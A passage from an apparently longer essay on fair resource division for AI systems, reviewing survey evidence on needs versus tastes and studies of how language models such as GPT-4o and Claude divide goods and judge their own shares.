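Respondents divided grapefruit between Jones and Smith. Jones got more out of each one, so he was easier to satisfy. Most respondents gave him less for that reason when he needed the fruit, but most did not when he only liked it. This fits the argument that a person with easily satisfied tastes shouldn't get a smaller share to make up for someone else's tastes being harder to satisfy. If an AI's wants are more like tastes than needs, these answers offer little support for giving it less because it is easy to satisfy.

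But the answers about tastes don't clearly support equal resources either. The most popular division gives each person twelve pieces of fruit, and Jones and Smith would reach it by trading from equal shares. It also produces the largest total benefit, and it follows from Nash's rule if both get nothing without a deal. Respondents could have chosen it for any of these reasons. Jones also values the twelfth grapefruit as much as the first, so he isn't a close match for an AI whose preferences level off.

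Equal resources and equal benefit conflict more directly in another question. Jones now needs a vitamin from grapefruit, but his body can use it only with another vitamin from avocados. Smith needs only the avocados. Of 110 respondents, 37% divided the fruit so that both benefited equally. Another 38% gave Jones all the grapefruit and split the avocados equally, although this left Jones with twice as much benefit as Smith.

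On Nash's graph, this problem is identical to the original vitamin problem, in which 82% equalized the benefit and 2% chose the equivalent of the other answer. (Yaari and Bar-Hillel accidentally left out one of the original options, but only 8% chose it in the original problem.) The difference supports Roemer's view that a theory of justice has to depend on which goods people are dividing. It also suggests that people may share a good equally when both parties need it, even if one of them benefits more from it.

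People also disagree about whether mistaken beliefs should matter. In one question, a man leaves his two sons $1,000. One son is convinced the estate is worth $1,200, the other is convinced it is worth $800, and neither will learn what the other receives. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each son $500, while 48% gave them $600 and $400 so that each would believe he had received half. The second answer is awkward for AIs, because a developer could lie about the value of a job, pay its AI half of the false figure, and call that fair.

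The survey's examination setting may have encouraged people to look for a correct answer, and the options listed how much vitamin each person would get, which may have drawn attention to those amounts. Still, people who answered in the more relaxed setting of a lecture gave similar responses, as did groups of economists.

### How language models divide things

A developer could also ask AI systems what they consider fair. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models for the fairest division in a set of problems that people had answered in an earlier study. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. Each answered every problem 100 times.

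One problem involves dividing three objects and five units of money among three people. The objects and money are the resource, and the benefit is the number of points each person assigns to what they get. The natural way to hand out the objects gives the three people 45, 40 and 45 points. If the second person also gets the money, everyone has 45, but the third person envies the first, whose object they value at 50. If the third person gets the money instead, nobody envies anyone, but the second person still has only 40.

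Among people, 55.1% chose equal satisfaction and 12.7% chose the envy-free division. GPT-4o chose equal satisfaction in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did. Across all the problems, the models usually favored efficient divisions, and they produced envy-free ones much more often than equally satisfying ones.

This may have more to do with ability than with values. When Hosseini and Khanna let the models choose from a list of divisions, GPT-4o picked equal satisfaction more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it. When the models had to propose a division themselves, they often gave out objects one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely leads to equal satisfaction. They also made mistakes when comparing numbers. Even when Hosseini and Khanna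 told GPT-4o that it cared about minimizing inequality, it did so in only about 17% of its answers.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, on divisions in which the model itself receives a share. The model plays one of four pirates sharing ten objects. In one example, it values the whole treasure at $236 and gets a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to it, which is more than a quarter of the total ($59). It then has to say whether its share is acceptable. In other versions, the model can keep its share or swap with another pirate. Han and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of 150 people.

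The models were more likely than people to accept envy-free divisions, and they distinguished more sharply between those and divisions that met weaker standards. They were also more in favor of swaps that helped both pirates. But they almost never agreed to a swap that left them worse off and helped another pirate, which people sometimes did. More advanced models weren't closer to human judgment. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model.

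A model that applied a strict envy test to the running example would give the nearly satiable AI $5,000. However, the pirates in the study were judging indivisible objects, and none of the study's standards compares one pirate's satisfaction with another's. The study therefore doesn't show whether newer models would choose equal satisfaction from a list, as GPT-4o did.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Han and colleagues read the written reasoning of three models and found that the wording affected which standard the models used more than the division itself did. Models that saw only their own share and had to say whether it was acceptable tended to compare it with a quarter of the total. When they could see every share and had the option to swap, they thought more about their own gain. The exception was envy-free divisions, where the models reasoned about envy however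 the question was worded.

Other studies found similar instability, which would make it hard to base an AI's pay on models' choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' preferences changed with how the researchers presented the options. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), limiting models to one-sentence answers made their allocations more efficient and less equal, and DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

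### How much these judgments count

Yaari and Bar-Hillel think that a theory of justice, like any other theory, should be tested against evidence, which in this case is people's moral judgments. They borrow Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium*, in which one revises principles to fit judgments but may eventually reject a judgment that conflicts with a convincing principle. They would count as evidence only the judgments that disinterested people make on reflection.

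Bargainers have a stake in the outcome. In 64% of the failures to agree in the hen experiment, the player with less to fall back on refused to earn less than their partner, even when the partner's first offer was better than no deal. Many players may therefore have made equal deals as much because they feared refusal as because they believed in equality. A developer wouldn't have to fear refusal from an AI that would accept a cent, so the developer might offer much less than the players in these experiments did.

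Surveys are better evidence, though a large majority can still be wrong. They are most useful for revealing distinctions that a rule leaves out. Anyone who wants to apply Nash's rule to both needs and tastes has to explain why most people treat the two differently, or why they are mistaken. Surveys are much less useful for choosing between, say, $457 and $1,000, because small changes in a question can change the answers a lot.

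None of these experiments involved a party that a small sum of money would almost completely satisfy. A survey could include one by asking people to divide $10,000 between a company and a worker who gets nearly everything they want from the first few hundred dollars. Some respondents would read that the worker is a monk, others a patient buying medicine, and others an AI. If people paid the monk $5,000 and the AI $457, the difference would reflect their views on whether AIs deserve fair treatment more than their views on how to measure a fair share.

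An AI's own judgment is a further problem, because the developer that trained it benefits if it accepts low pay. When Han and colleagues trained two models on people's answers to the pirate questions, the models mostly learned to copy the most common answer. A developer could presumably also train an AI to call $457 fair, intentionally or not. An objection to $457 would be more informative, because the developer would have had little reason to train the AI to object.
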